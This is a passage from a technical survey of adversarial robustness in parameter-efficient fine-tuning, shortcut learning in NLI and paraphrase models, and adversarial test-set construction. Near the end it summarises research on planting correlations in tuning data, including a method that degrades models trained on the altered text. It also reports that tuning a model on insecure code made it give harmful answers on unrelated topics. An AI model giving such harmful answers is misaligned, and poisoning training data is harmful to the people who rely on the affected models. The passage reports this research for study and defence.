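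| Full fine-tuning, TRADES | 84.0 | 61.7 | 56.8 | 54.2 | 36.5 |

An evaluator who ran only the transfer attack would rank the two weakest models as the most robust. A perturbation may fail to transfer because the target resists perturbations in general or because the source and target are sensitive to different ones, so a failed transfer attack does not show that a model is robust. The query attack exposed the two models' weakness without access to any weights, so keeping the tuned prompt secret would not have protected them.

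ADAPT's headline accuracy of about 40%, measured under adaptive PGD, also overstates its robustness. AutoAttack cut its accuracy to about half that, well below the 36.5% for full fine-tuning. The gap was smaller on CIFAR-100, the 100-class version of the collection, where ADAPT scored up to 7.9% under AutoAttack and full fine-tuning scored 10.0%.

Another experiment varied the location of the trained parameters while keeping their number fixed. With 96 trainable vectors all at the first layer, accuracy under adaptive PGD was 18.3%. Spreading the 96 vectors over all 12 layers raised it to 25.2%, and raised accuracy on unaltered images from 27.3% to 40.2%. Eskandar and colleagues suggest that a prompt at the input only changes the data fed to a fragile network, while vectors at every layer change what the network computes. The frozen base evidently limits robustness, but the limit depends on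 both where a method intervenes and how many parameters it trains.

In speech recognition, *TransferBreaker* (2026) takes the opposite approach to ADAPT and deliberately trains on attacks computed against the public base model. It assumes the attacker has that model but not the privately tuned one. Against such an attacker, this worked substantially better than training on attacks against the current model. The approach makes sense if the attacker is restricted to the base model. But training against the base model also produced the misleading results for prompt-tuned classifiers, so a defence of this kind needs separate tests with adaptive and query attacks.

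### Sparse tuning, LoRA and full adversarial training

LoRA can change every entry of a weight matrix, but only in a few independent ways. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) instead change a few entries freely and freeze the rest. Their method, SAFT, first trains adversarially for a short period and records the size of each weight's gradient. Within the transformer's main matrices, it then selects the 5% of weights with the largest gradients and trains only those. In the larger vision transformer, ViT-B, these weights make up 3.6% of all parameters.

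The table compares SAFT with LoRA at rank 32 and with adversarial training of all weights, allowing perturbations of up to 8/255. ViT-S is a smaller vision transformer, and Swin-B is a related design. Each cell gives accuracy on unaltered images, then accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Model and dataset | Full | LoRA | SAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | 85.0 / 41.2 | 79.5 / 38.6 | 82.6 / 41.6 |
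| ViT-S, CIFAR-10 | 83.1 / 40.5 | 75.6 / 35.0 | 78.1 / 38.5 |
| Swin-B, CIFAR-10 | 72.0 / 35.9 | 67.3 / 29.9 | 67.4 / 33.2 |
| ViT-B, CIFAR-100 | 64.1 / 22.6 | 60.8 / 19.8 | 62.6 / 21.8 |
| ViT-B, TinyImageNet | 58.8 / 14.9 | 55.5 / 4.9 | 54.4 / 14.3 |

SAFT was more robust than LoRA in every case, and LoRA lost nearly all its robustness on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. SAFT's lead over full training on ViT-B and CIFAR-10 was only 0.4 points, which is within the sampling error of a test on 10,000 images. The lead disappeared with MART, a form of adversarial training that gives more weight to images the model gets wrong, where full training reached 44.7% under AutoAttack, SAFT 40.5% and LoRA 38.0%.

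The choice of weights matters more than their number. When Wang and colleagues trained as many weights as SAFT does but picked them at random, accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack was 11.9%, compared with 44.4% for SAFT. Picking the weights with the largest gradients on unaltered images gave 25.4%. Training only 1% of the weights still gave 43.7% when they were chosen using gradients from attacked images.

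Wang and colleagues conclude that LoRA's weakness comes from its low rank. DoRA, a variant that trains the size of each weight vector separately from its direction, did better than LoRA but still worse than SAFT. However, the paper reports results for these methods only at rank 32 and describes a single starting learning rate of 0.04 for all models. A higher rank or a learning rate chosen for LoRA might have given better results, especially on TinyImageNet.

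These experiments also lend some support to the idea that fewer trainable parameters limit overfitting. On ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, LoRA was 2 points less robust to PGD than full training. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of images in the same classes, LoRA was more robust, at 27.1% compared with 25.1% for full training, and SAFT reached 28.2%. Full training still had the highest accuracy on unaltered images, and LoRA was again the least robust on a corrupted version of TinyImageNet.

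SAFT reduced peak memory from 6.6 to 5.6 gigabytes but did not save time, because it still calculates the gradient for every weight. Its main advantage is therefore that it needs less memory and storage.

### Text classifiers and new parameters

Some of the fragility of tuned language models comes from the parameters that developers add. Developers usually turn a pretrained language model into a classifier by attaching a new output layer (a head) with random starting values, then training the whole model. Raman, Maini and colleagues (2023), in *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust*, left out the new head but still trained all the weights, so their method is not parameter-efficient. They added a sentence with a gap, such as "This movie is ...", to each input and read the answer from the words the model predicted for the gap.

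They tested this with RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with similar ones until the classifier fails, reduced the usual model's accuracy from 80.6% to 28.2%. The accuracy of the model tuned through a prompt fell from 82.0% to 42.9%. Adding single-step adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 39.0% for the usual model and 52.2% for the prompt-tuned one. Across three datasets and four attacks, tuning through a prompt improved accuracy under attack by about 8 points on average.

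Part of that gain came from averaging predictions over four prompts. With only one prompt, accuracy on BoolQ under TextFooler was 35.9%. Raman and colleagues got 37.4% by keeping the usual method but removing the larger of the head's two randomly initialized layers, and 37.5% by training a simple head before the rest of the model. So on BoolQ, avoiding a large randomly initialized head helped about as much as using a single prompt. On AG News, a set of news articles, the single prompt did about 2 points better than either change to the head.

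Raman and colleagues also attribute the gain in robustness to the similarity between filling a gap in a prompt and the model's pretraining task. Their evidence is that prompt-based tuning did not make a RoBERTa model without pretraining more robust. But such a model has no useful features for a randomly initialized head to damage, so the result fits either explanation.

The accuracies under attack probably understate these models' robustness. Human readers gave the expected label to 74% of successful TextFooler examples, compared with 85% of the original texts. Some of the attacks must have changed the meaning or made it unclear, and a classifier that changed its answer in those cases may not have been wrong.

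In *Small Data, Big Noise*, Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026) combined adversarial training with parameter-efficient tuning of text models. Their basic method perturbs the word embeddings with the fast gradient sign method and updates only the parameters that the tuning method trains. On a small part of Banking77, a dataset of bank customers' questions, it raised LoRA's accuracy on unaltered text by 23.6 percentage points. The gain was 16.0 points for BitFit, 13.3 for adapters and 1.3 for full fine-tuning.

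Cohen and colleagues suggest that a small set of parameters makes the adversarial signal more effective when data are scarce. However, they report gains over each method's own baseline, and a method that starts lower has more room to improve. The gains were also smaller on text with replaced, deleted or swapped words (17 to 19 points for LoRA) than on clean text, so the gap between the two widened. Most of the benefit seems to come from the models learning the task better from few examples. Because the noise was random, the test does not measure resistance to an attacker who searches for the worst change.

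The basic method barely improved accuracy on words with character errors. On BLESS, a word-relation task, LoRA's accuracy on words with a deleted letter was 60.7% without the method and 60.8% with it. A missing letter can change how the model splits a word into tokens, which moves the embeddings much further than the small perturbations used in training. A second version also trained on the single-character edits that its gradient estimate ranked as most harmful, and reached 65.1%.

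### Soft prompts as perturbations

Tuning itself can produce something very like an adversarial perturbation. Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues (2025), in *Wayward Concepts in Multimodal Models*, trained 4,800 embeddings to represent visual concepts in three models that take text prompts. Stable Diffusion generates images, OWL-v2 locates objects and a version of CLIP classifies pictures. Each embedding started from an ordinary word, which Trabucco and colleagues call its anchor, and had to stay close to it:

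‖v − a‖ ≤ δ·D

Here v is the learned embedding, a is the anchor's embedding, and D is the distance from the anchor to the nearest other word. If δ is below 0.5, the anchor remains the closest word to v, since every other word is more than D/2 away from v.

Performance stopped improving at about δ = 0.5. Within that distance of almost any word, the researchers could find an embedding that made the model produce or recognise an unrelated concept. For example, a vector close to "strawberry" made Stable Diffusion draw a sombrero. Anchoring the embedding to an unrelated word worked as well as anchoring it to a related one.

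They then cut off the text encoder after different numbers of layers. With only the early layers, Stable Diffusion still generated strawberries, and the sombrero appeared only when they included the late layers. So the embedding began as a slight variation on one word, and the encoder turned it into another concept, much as a classifier can turn a small change in pixels into a different label. The comparison is limited because the developer wants this outcome, and an attacker could exploit it only by altering the embeddings directly.

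These learned prompts transferred poorly between models. Gupta and colleagues had found the same for soft prompts used as attacks, but they copied the vectors unchanged. Trabucco and colleagues first fitted a linear map from one model's embeddings to another's, using more than 40,000 words that both models share. After this conversion, ordinary words left out of the fitting worked almost as well as with the target model's own embeddings, but learned prompts lost much of their effect.

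The trained prompt probably failed to transfer because optimisation finds directions in which one particular text encoder is unusually sensitive. Different coordinates in the embedding space cannot fully explain the failure, since the map corrected for them well enough to transfer ordinary words. Being slightly away from a real word does not explain it either, since randomly chosen vectors near those words also transferred. If sensitivity is the cause, a developer who moves to a new model would have to train the prompt again, even if the two models represent ordinary words in much the same way.

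## How spurious correlations in training data make tuned models brittle

A tuned model can fail on new inputs without any attacker because it has learned a rule that works only on data like its training data. A correlation is spurious when a feature predicts the label in the training data but does not determine it in the task, and a shortcut is a decision rule learned from such a correlation. The fragile image features that Ilyas and colleagues described also predict labels, but an attacker has to alter an image to exploit them, whereas a shortcut in a text model fails on ordinary sentences. Standard test sets seldom reveal shortcuts because they usually come from the same source as the training data and contain the same correlations.

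### How word overlap comes to predict entailment

In natural language inference, a model decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis. For the MNLI dataset, crowdworkers were given premises and wrote the hypotheses. Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, suggest that workers saved effort by reusing the premise's words when they needed an entailed sentence. Word overlap would then predict entailment because of how workers wrote the hypotheses.

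Suppose a training set has 10,000 premise-hypothesis pairs, and in 1,000 of them every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. Of those 1,000 pairs, 990 are entailments. A model that answers "entailment" whenever the overlap is complete gets those 990 right, and learning the 10 exceptions would raise its training accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. On an adversarial test set where every pair has full overlap but only half are entailments, the same rule scores 50%, no better than guessing.

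Training minimises a loss instead of counting errors, but the incentive is small by that measure too. If the model gives entailment a probability of 99% for every full-overlap pair, the average loss on those pairs is

−0.99 ln 0.99 − 0.01 ln 0.01 ≈ 0.056

Averaged over all 10,000 pairs, this is 0.0056. A model that guesses evenly among MNLI's three labels (entailment, neutral and contradiction) has a loss of ln 3, about 1.10, which is nearly 200 times as large. Most of the loss that training can remove therefore comes from other sources.

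In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) found 2,419 pairs in MNLI's training set in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. Of these, 2,158 are entailments and 261 are not, so a model that always predicts entailment for such pairs is right 89% of the time. Learning every exception would add less than 0.07 percentage points of accuracy, because the training set has 392,702 pairs. In 133 of the exceptions, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as when "I don't care" is followed by "I care". A model can get these right by learning a second shortcut about negation, without using word order.

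### Three shortcuts in HANS

McCoy and colleagues built HANS to test for three shortcuts, which they call heuristics. Each is a special case of the one before it. The table gives an example on which each heuristic fails, and the accuracy (in per cent) of BERT, a 2018 language model, after tuning on MNLI.

| Rule: the premise entails... | Premise and wrongly inferred hypothesis | BERT where the rule is right | BERT where the rule is wrong |
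|---|---|---|---|
| any sentence made of its words (lexical overlap) | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 95 | 16 |
| any unbroken run of its words (subsequence) | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 99 | 4 |
| any complete phrase in its grammatical structure (constituent) | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 98 | 16 |

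For each rule, they wrote five templates for pairs where it gives the right answer and five for pairs where it does not, then generated 1,000 pairs from each template, for a total of 30,000. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in any order, so a model could not reject a hypothesis just because it sounded absurd. They also used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant constructions. HANS has two labels, so an answer of "neutral" or "contradiction" counts as non-entailment.

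BERT scored 84% on MNLI's own test set. Three older models, trained on MNLI without BERT's pretraining, scored 67% to 77% on that set but at most 11% on any of the three groups where the rules fail. BERT's accuracy also varied within each group. It was right on 39% of pairs such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", but on none of the pairs that swapped subject and object.

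People found HANS harder than MNLI, but crowdworkers were almost as accurate on entailments (75%) as on non-entailments (77%). They averaged 76% overall, excluding 105 of the 200 participants, who had failed simple control questions. Three linguists averaged 97%. Ambiguous or difficult sentences might explain a generally low score, but not BERT's near-perfect accuracy on one label and near-zero accuracy on the other.

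### PAWS and paraphrase

The same shortcut appears in paraphrase detection, the task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) examined Quora Question Pairs (QQP), a collection of 400,000 question pairs from the website Quora. Only about 1,000 pairs contained exactly the same words, and about 80% of those were paraphrases. A model trained on QQP therefore gets few training examples like "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York".

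To produce many such pairs, they swapped words or phrases of the same type within a sentence and used a language model to filter out unnatural results. Most swaps changed the meaning. For sentences from Wikipedia, they also translated text into German and back, which usually preserved the meaning while changing some words or their order. Five people judged each pair, and the final set contains only pairs on which at least four agreed. PAWS has 108,463 pairs from the two sources.

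BERT tuned on QQP scored 90.5% on QQP's test set and 33.5% on the Quora part of PAWS. About 31% of the pairs in that part are paraphrases, so BERT did little better than a model that always answered "paraphrase" and much worse than one that always answered "not a paraphrase".

### How the shortcut grows with more training data

BERT might have had this weakness before anyone tuned it. Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, could check this because they tested RoBERTa-large in a way that needs no tuning. They put a blank between the two sentences and compared the probabilities the model assigned to words such as "Yes", "Maybe" and "No". They then tuned all of its weights on 16, 32, 64, 128, 256 or 512 examples per label, using five random samples of each size, and reported the median.

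They did this for three tasks, each with its own adversarial test set. The third pairing was SNLI, another inference dataset, with the Scramble Test, which swaps the two people in comparisons such as "The woman is more cheerful than the man." The table gives accuracy in per cent, except for QQP and PAWS, where it gives F1 scores. All the tuned models were trained on 512 examples per label.

| Training | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS | SNLI | Scramble |
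|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 51.1 | 62.6 | 35.4 | 51.8 | 49.7 | 64.7 |
| All weights | 84.3 | 54.8 | 82.1 | 29.6 | 88.1 | 50.1 |
| All weights, with a distance penalty | 82.7 | 60.2 | 81.5 | 37.1 | 87.6 | 55.4 |
| First 18 layers frozen | 76.5 | 61.6 | 78.6 | 35.6 | 84.5 | 45.3 |
| First 12 layers frozen | 83.5 | 54.3 | 81.9 | 35.3 | 87.1 | 50.5 |
| First 6 layers frozen | 84.2 | 52.9 | 82.1 | 32.7 | 87.9 | 50.1 |
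| New output layer instead of a prompt | 81.4 | 52.6 | 80.9 | 26.8 | 86.5 | 49.8 |

Tuning raised every standard score but lowered every adversarial one. The 7.8-point drop on HANS understates the change, because HANS also includes pairs for which the overlap rule gives the correct answer. In the lexical-overlap part of HANS, as the training data grew, accuracy rose to 100% on entailments but fell below 10% on non-entailments.

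The untuned model was not good at these tasks either. It scored 62.6% on HANS, where guessing would score 50%. F1 combines the share of predicted duplicates that are real with the share of real duplicates that the model finds. The PAWS figures probably average F1 over both labels, in which case coin flips would score about 48% on a set with 31% duplicates, and calling every pair a duplicate would score about 24%. RoBERTa therefore went from slightly better than guessing to nearly always answering "duplicate". Tuning made a weak but fairly balanced classifier strong but dependent on overlap.

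Utama and colleagues found the same pattern with three other prompt templates for MNLI and with three other models. For example, BERT-large's accuracy on HANS fell from 55.4% to 50.0% as its accuracy on MNLI rose from 45.3% to 70.9%.

The MNLI models learned the shortcut from only 1,536 training pairs, 512 for each of three labels. At the rates McCoy and colleagues counted, this sample would contain about nine pairs with full overlap, including one exception. That seems too few for RoBERTa to have learned the rule so firmly, so it probably also learned from partial overlap, treating entailment as more likely with each additional shared word.

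### The penalty and the frozen layers

To limit the damage, Utama and colleagues added a penalty for moving the weights away from their pretrained values. If θᵢ is a weight during tuning and θᵢ* its pretrained value, training minimises

L = α·L_task + (1 − α)·(λ/2)·Σᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where L_task is the ordinary loss on the examples and λ, set to 5,000, controls the strength of the penalty. The value of α rises during training and passes one half after 60% of the steps, so the penalty dominates at first and the task takes over later.

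The penalty recovered 5.4 of the 7.8 points lost on HANS, but only about a third of the loss on PAWS and on the Scramble Test. It lowered the MNLI score by 1.6 points and scores on the other standard sets by less. It helped most with a moderate amount of data, around 32 examples per label.

Freezing layers gave mixed results. With the first 18 of RoBERTa's 24 layers frozen, HANS accuracy was higher than with the penalty, but compared with tuning all the weights, MNLI accuracy fell by 7.8 points and the Scramble score fell to 45.3%. Freezing 6 or 12 layers improved PAWS but slightly lowered HANS. Freezing some weights does not prevent a shortcut if the remaining ones can still learn it, and freezing whole layers is too crude a test to predict how LoRA will behave.

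### Forgetting, missing counterexamples and easy features

Utama and colleagues interpret the decline as catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an earlier ability when it trains on new data. The penalty's success fits this account, but the penalty would also help if the model were instead learning a shortcut, because keeping weights near their starting values makes anything new harder to learn.

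Their experiments on training length are more informative. A model tuned on 32 examples per label, for as many steps as one pass through the 512-example sets, did better on HANS than the one tuned on more data. Accuracy on HANS non-entailments also fell soon after training began, then levelled off however long training continued. If the updates were gradually erasing what the model knew, the number of steps should matter more than the number of examples. But a larger sample gives the model more evidence that overlap goes with entailment.

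The scarcity of counterexamples explains why training does not correct the overlap rule, but not why the model learns it. A model that analysed grammar correctly would fit the MNLI data at least as well. The model may learn the overlap rule because some features are easier to learn than others, and Utama and colleagues cite earlier work by Warstadt and colleagues on models' tendency to use surface features over grammatical ones. McCoy and colleagues also found a small effect of architecture. SPINN, which uses each sentence's parse tree, scored 6% on the subsequence exceptions and 11% on the constituent exceptions, while the two other models without pretraining scored 1% to 3%. All these scores are so far below 50% that architecture cannot be the main difficulty.

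When two rules fit the training data almost equally well, chance may decide which one a model learns. *UNMASK* (2026), which describes a method for finding shortcuts, reports that BERT's accuracy was 84.6% ± 0.2 points on MNLI but 9.5% ± 9.8 points on the lexical-overlap pairs in HANS that are not entailments. Min and colleagues got about 28% on the same group over 100 training runs. A developer choosing among these models by MNLI score would have had almost no information about which ones relied most on overlap.

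### What added counterexamples repair

Min and colleagues tested two possible reasons why BERT fails on HANS after tuning on MNLI. BERT may already represent who did what to whom, but training on MNLI may not have taught it to use this knowledge to judge entailment. In that case, a few counterexamples of one kind should improve its handling of many constructions. Alternatively, BERT may lack this knowledge and would then need many examples of each construction.

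In one study, researchers swapped the subject and object of sentences from MNLI and paired each original with its swapped version. For example, they paired "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" with "16 El Grecos contain this small collection" and labeled the pair "neutral". They added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to the training set. With the largest addition, accuracy on HANS examples where the sentences share words but the first does not entail the second rose from 28% to 73%, while accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%. Adding pairs with randomly shuffled words and random labels did not help.

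Accuracy also rose on constructions that the added pairs did not contain. It went from 33% to 83% on exceptions involving relative clauses, such as "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw" and "The banker called the tourists", and from 41% to 89% on those involving prepositional phrases. These gains support the view that BERT had relevant knowledge it was not using. The results on passive sentences fit the other explanation better, since accuracy there reached only 13%. Adding passive sentences to the training data gave an even lower accuracy of 1%. Accuracy on subsequence exceptions improved only moderately overall.

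A shortcut can weaken even if the correlation remains in the training data. Adding 405 pairs raised the number of exceptions in MNLI from 261 to about 666, but the overlap rule was still right on roughly 76% of full-overlap pairs. Yet BERT then got every subject-object swap in HANS right, compared with 53% when only 101 pairs were added. The kind of counterexample matters as well as the number. Many of MNLI's original exceptions could be explained by negation, whereas a swapped sentence differs from the original only in word order.

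McCoy and colleagues had earlier added 30,000 pairs to BERT's training data, made from the same templates as HANS but with none of the HANS pairs themselves. BERT then scored 100% on all six parts of HANS. To find out whether it had merely memorised the templates, they repeated the training five times, leaving out six of the 30 templates each time so that every template was left out once.

BERT correctly rejected every subject-object swap without having seen that template, but in other cases it had learned a new shortcut in place of the old one. After training with the two templates below left out, it correctly judged that "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" does not entail "The senators ran". But it also denied that "Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors" entails "The banker ran", getting only 3% of such pairs right, compared with 100% before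 the added training. Its accuracy on entailments from passive sentences fell from 100% to zero when that template was left out, probably because the training data still included passive sentences labelled as non-entailments.

The improvement also depended on sentence length. On another set of reordered comparisons, the added HANS-like pairs raised BERT's accuracy on non-entailments from 28% to 73% for short sentences, which make up most of HANS, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

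Training on PAWS had a similar effect on paraphrase identification. Adding about 12,000 Quora pairs from PAWS raised BERT's accuracy on PAWS's Quora test pairs from 33.5% to 85.0%, while its QQP accuracy stayed at 90.5%. A model that ignores word order gained only one point, as expected, because it cannot represent the word-order differences it has to learn.

Zhang and colleagues used DIIN, a smaller model, to test whether the repair carried over to another source of text. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a model ranks real paraphrases above other pairs. On Wikipedia pairs, DIIN scored 46.0% after training on QQP alone, 70.5% after adding PAWS pairs from Quora, and 92.9% after adding pairs from Wikipedia. So about half of the possible gain carried over from Quora to Wikipedia.

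Researchers can also change the training method instead of adding examples. *UNMASK* searches for features that may act as shortcuts, then trains BERT so that examples those features already predict have less influence. This raised accuracy on the lexical-overlap exceptions from 9.5% to 54.3% and lowered accuracy on MNLI by about one point. But the result varied by about 19 points around the average, so a developer could not count on a single run to achieve it.

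*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected 124 spurious patterns and tested 15 models that answer questions about images, including some of the strongest at the time. Tuning on synthetic examples improved performance on patterns that were not in the tuning data, which is broader transfer than from one grammatical construction to another. However, the tuning also lowered overall performance somewhat, which did not happen in the best results for text.

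### Shortcuts in tuned large language models

Larger models still make overlap errors, though fewer than BERT. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) reports that a prompt-based method using Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 98.9% on HANS entailments and 42.3% on non-entailments, where McCoy's BERT averaged 12%. The Llama model still labeled most non-entailments as entailments. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for overlap effects in internal vectors and found that instruction tuning improved the representation of meaning but did not necessarily remove these effects. The errors were most common in the middle layers.

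Researchers have also planted new correlations in the tuning data to see whether large models pick them up. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tuned OLMo-2 models of 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 statements of fact. Each type of fact, such as the country a place belongs to or the genre of a work, had its own sentence structure. The instruction-tuned models completed 92% to 94% of statements correctly when a fact had its usual structure, but 40% to 51% when it had the structure of another subject area. On these mismatched statements, the largest model did no better than the smallest.

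This shows that size did not protect the models, but the test almost forced them to use sentence structure. Shaib and colleagues used neutral wording, such as "X is associated with Y", so that the sentence itself did not reveal whether the answer should be a country or a genre. Structure alone was not enough either, since accuracy was at most 24% when they filled the familiar structure with random words of the right grammatical type.

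Evidence from models that the researchers did not tune is mixed. On a set of tweets, switching the prompts to a structure from another task lowered OLMo-2-7B's accuracy from 85% to 48% when the prompts used synonyms of the original words. The same switch left the much larger Llama-4-Maverick at 33% on the tweets and lowered its accuracy on an inference task only from 84% to 81%. With antonyms, however, its accuracy on the tweets fell from 67% to 22%.

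A planted correlation can make tuning harmful even on ordinary test data. *Towards Operationalizing Right to Data Protection* (Java, Shahid and Agarwal, 2024) presents a method meant to stop companies from training on public text without permission. The method finds rare words strongly associated with a label and inserts them at random places in the training texts. For example, film reviews that mention the director Christopher Nolan might be mostly positive, although his name does not make a review positive. Models including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 did worse on clean test data after tuning on the altered texts than with no tuning. In Utama's experiments, by contrast, tuning harmed only the adversarial scores, because the standard test data shared the correlation.

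Such errors can also escape safeguards against false statements. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025), researchers linked certain family names with personal attributes in synthetic training data. As the correlation became stronger, models gave more confident false answers that followed it. Neither training the models to decline questions they could not answer nor trying to detect the errors from their internal states solved the problem.

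Tuning can reduce a model's reliance on an existing shortcut if the new data contradict it. *Spurious Correlations and Beyond* (2025) tested whether models could identify drug use from clinical notes. An untuned 70-billion-parameter Llama wrongly reported drug use in 66% of the relevant notes that mentioned alcohol use and 29% of those that did not. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama tuned on clinical notes, the rates were 32% and 12%. The gap between the two kinds of notes shrank from 37 to 20 points, but a mention of alcohol still more than doubled the error rate. The tuned model made fewer errors on both kinds of notes, so it may have improved more by learning the task than by learning to ignore alcohol. The models also differ in size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of tuning.

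*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) treats unwanted changes in a model's general behaviour as shortcuts. It starts from a finding by Betley and colleagues that tuning a model to write insecure code also made it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Every training example combined insecure code with the manner of someone hiding malicious intent, so the data did not separate the two. When Betley's group presented the same code as teaching material, the broader harm did not appear.

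Gilligan-Lee and colleagues propose a way to find the unwanted part without knowing in advance what it is. They assume that the gradient from example i has two components,

gᵢ = aᵢ·S + Tᵢ

where S is the same matrix for every example, aᵢ is a positive number, and Tᵢ covers the task itself. The S components add up across examples, while the effects of a varied task spread over many directions. The strongest single direction in the total weight change should therefore be close to S. They tune the model once with LoRA to find this direction, discard the result, and tune again while removing that direction from every gradient.

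In a 32-billion-parameter coding model, the method eliminated the harmful answers and kept 98% of the tuned model's performance on the task. In a smaller model tuned on bad medical advice, it reduced harmful answers about fivefold. Tuning a model on financial advice from a right-leaning set of Reddit posts had shifted its answers on unrelated political topics, and the method more than halved that shift.

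The method depends on the spurious part being the strongest consistent signal in the data. Any weight change has a strongest direction, and if the intended task is very uniform, that direction may represent the task rather than a shortcut. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues recommend that developers inspect the direction before deciding whether to remove it, which still requires someone to recognise the shortcut.

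## What a score on an adversarial test set measures

A score on an adversarial test set is good evidence about one known weakness and much weaker evidence about how a model will handle new data in general. Researchers build these sets to expose shortcuts that ordinary test data miss. But a low score can also come from disputed labels, or from items that the makers kept because one model got them wrong. A high score may only mean that the model has learned the set's patterns.

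### Four ways to make a test set harder

One way to build an adversarial test set is to add distracting text to existing items. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) did this with SQuAD, a collection of over 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, to create Adversarial SQuAD. One paragraph mentions that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the question asks which quarterback was 38 in that game. Jia and Liang added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV," and a model that had answered correctly then answered "Jeff Dean".

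A program writes these sentences by changing key words in the question, picking a fake answer from a fixed list and combining the two into a statement. Crowdworkers then correct the grammar and reject any sentence that contradicts the real answer. In the main version, AddSent, the researchers try up to five approved sentences on the model under test and keep the one that lowers its score the most. In AddOneSent, they choose one at random, so every model gets the same items.

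*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) alters items from GLUE, a benchmark that combines several language tasks. The resulting test set, AdvGLUE, covers five of those tasks and uses 14 attack methods, including typos, synonyms, changed sentence structure and irrelevant additions. In one item, the task is to classify whether a sentence answers a question about the population of the Dutch Republic. The sentence breaks off just before the number, so it doesn't answer the question. When the researchers added a meaningless web link after the question, the models classified the sentence as an answer.

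In *Adversarial NLI* (ANLI), Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave crowdworkers a passage and a label, and asked them to write a hypothesis that fitted the label but that a model would misclassify. The workers saw the model's answer after each attempt and could try again. One passage defines melee weapons as weapons for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast to ranged weapons. A worker wrote "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat", which contradicts the passage, but the model classified it as an entailment. The test set contains only items that the model misclassified and whose labels other people confirmed.

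ANLI has three rounds. The examples were meant to fool BERT in the first round and groups of RoBERTa models in the second and third. Before each new round, the researchers added the previous round's examples to the training data.

Researchers can also filter an existing test set by a model's errors. *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference* (Asael, Ziegler and Belinkov, 2021) uses "hard" test sets, which keep only the pairs that a model gets wrong when given the hypothesis without the premise. An invented example is the premise "The street is empty" with the hypothesis "Nobody is in the street". The hypothesis-only model would probably answer "contradiction", because negation words in a hypothesis often go with contradiction in the training data. The correct label is entailment, so the pair would stay in the set.

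A more elaborate filter, AFLite, uses a pretrained model's internal vectors. The researcher trains many simple classifiers on these vectors, each on a random part of the data, and has them predict the labels of examples they have not seen. An example's predictability is

p = (number of correct predictions) / (number of predictions)

The filter removes the most predictable examples and repeats the procedure on the rest, until few examples are easy enough to remove.

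### The argument for adversarial test sets

The case for treating these scores as a measure of generalisation runs as follows:

1. Ordinary test data come from the same source as the training data and contain the same spurious correlations.
2. In the adversarial set, these correlations no longer predict the right answer.
3. A large fall in accuracy on the adversarial set therefore shows that the model relied on a shortcut.
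4. So the adversarial score measures how well the model generalises out of distribution.

There is strong evidence that ordinary test data share the training data's correlations. On SNLI, a standard inference dataset, Asael and colleagues found that a BERT model given only the hypothesis got 70.8% of the ordinary test set right, while guessing among the three labels would get about 33%. Nobody can tell whether one sentence follows from another without reading both, so the extra accuracy must come from patterns in how people wrote the hypotheses. The same model got 32.1% of the hard set right.

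That hard set removes the advantage of one kind of cue, but an adversarial set may also introduce new ones. Jia and Liang retrained the BiDAF model on data that included distracting sentences. Its F1 score, which here measures word overlap with the correct answer, rose from 34.8 to 70.4 on AddSent. They then moved the distracting sentence to the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers. The retrained model scored 39.2, only slightly above the original model's 34.3. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject answers like "Jeff Dean".

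*Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) gives the same explanation and recommends training on more varied distracting sentences. A developer who trains on examples generated by the same method as the test set can therefore greatly raise the score without making the model much better at finding answers.

### What else can lower the score

A fall in accuracy shows reliance on a shortcut only if nothing else about the new items would cause the fall. Jia and Liang checked whether people also found the altered paragraphs harder. The average F1 score of 16 models fell from 75.4 to 36.4 on AddSent and to 46.6 on AddOneSent, while people's scores fell from 92.6 to 79.5 on AddSent and to 89.2 on AddOneSent. Some of the human decline on AddSent comes from keeping only the worst result from up to five versions of each item, so an ordinary lapse on any one version lowers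 the score.

The wrong answers themselves are more direct evidence. The four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely took their answer from the added sentence in 96.6% of their failures on AddSent. People did so in only 27.3% of theirs. The BiDAF ensemble also succeeded more often when the question repeated a phrase from the original paragraph. The question shared a run of four words with the paragraph in 41.5% of the ensemble's successes, but in only 21.0% of its failures. Both results are consistent with a model that looks for matching words.

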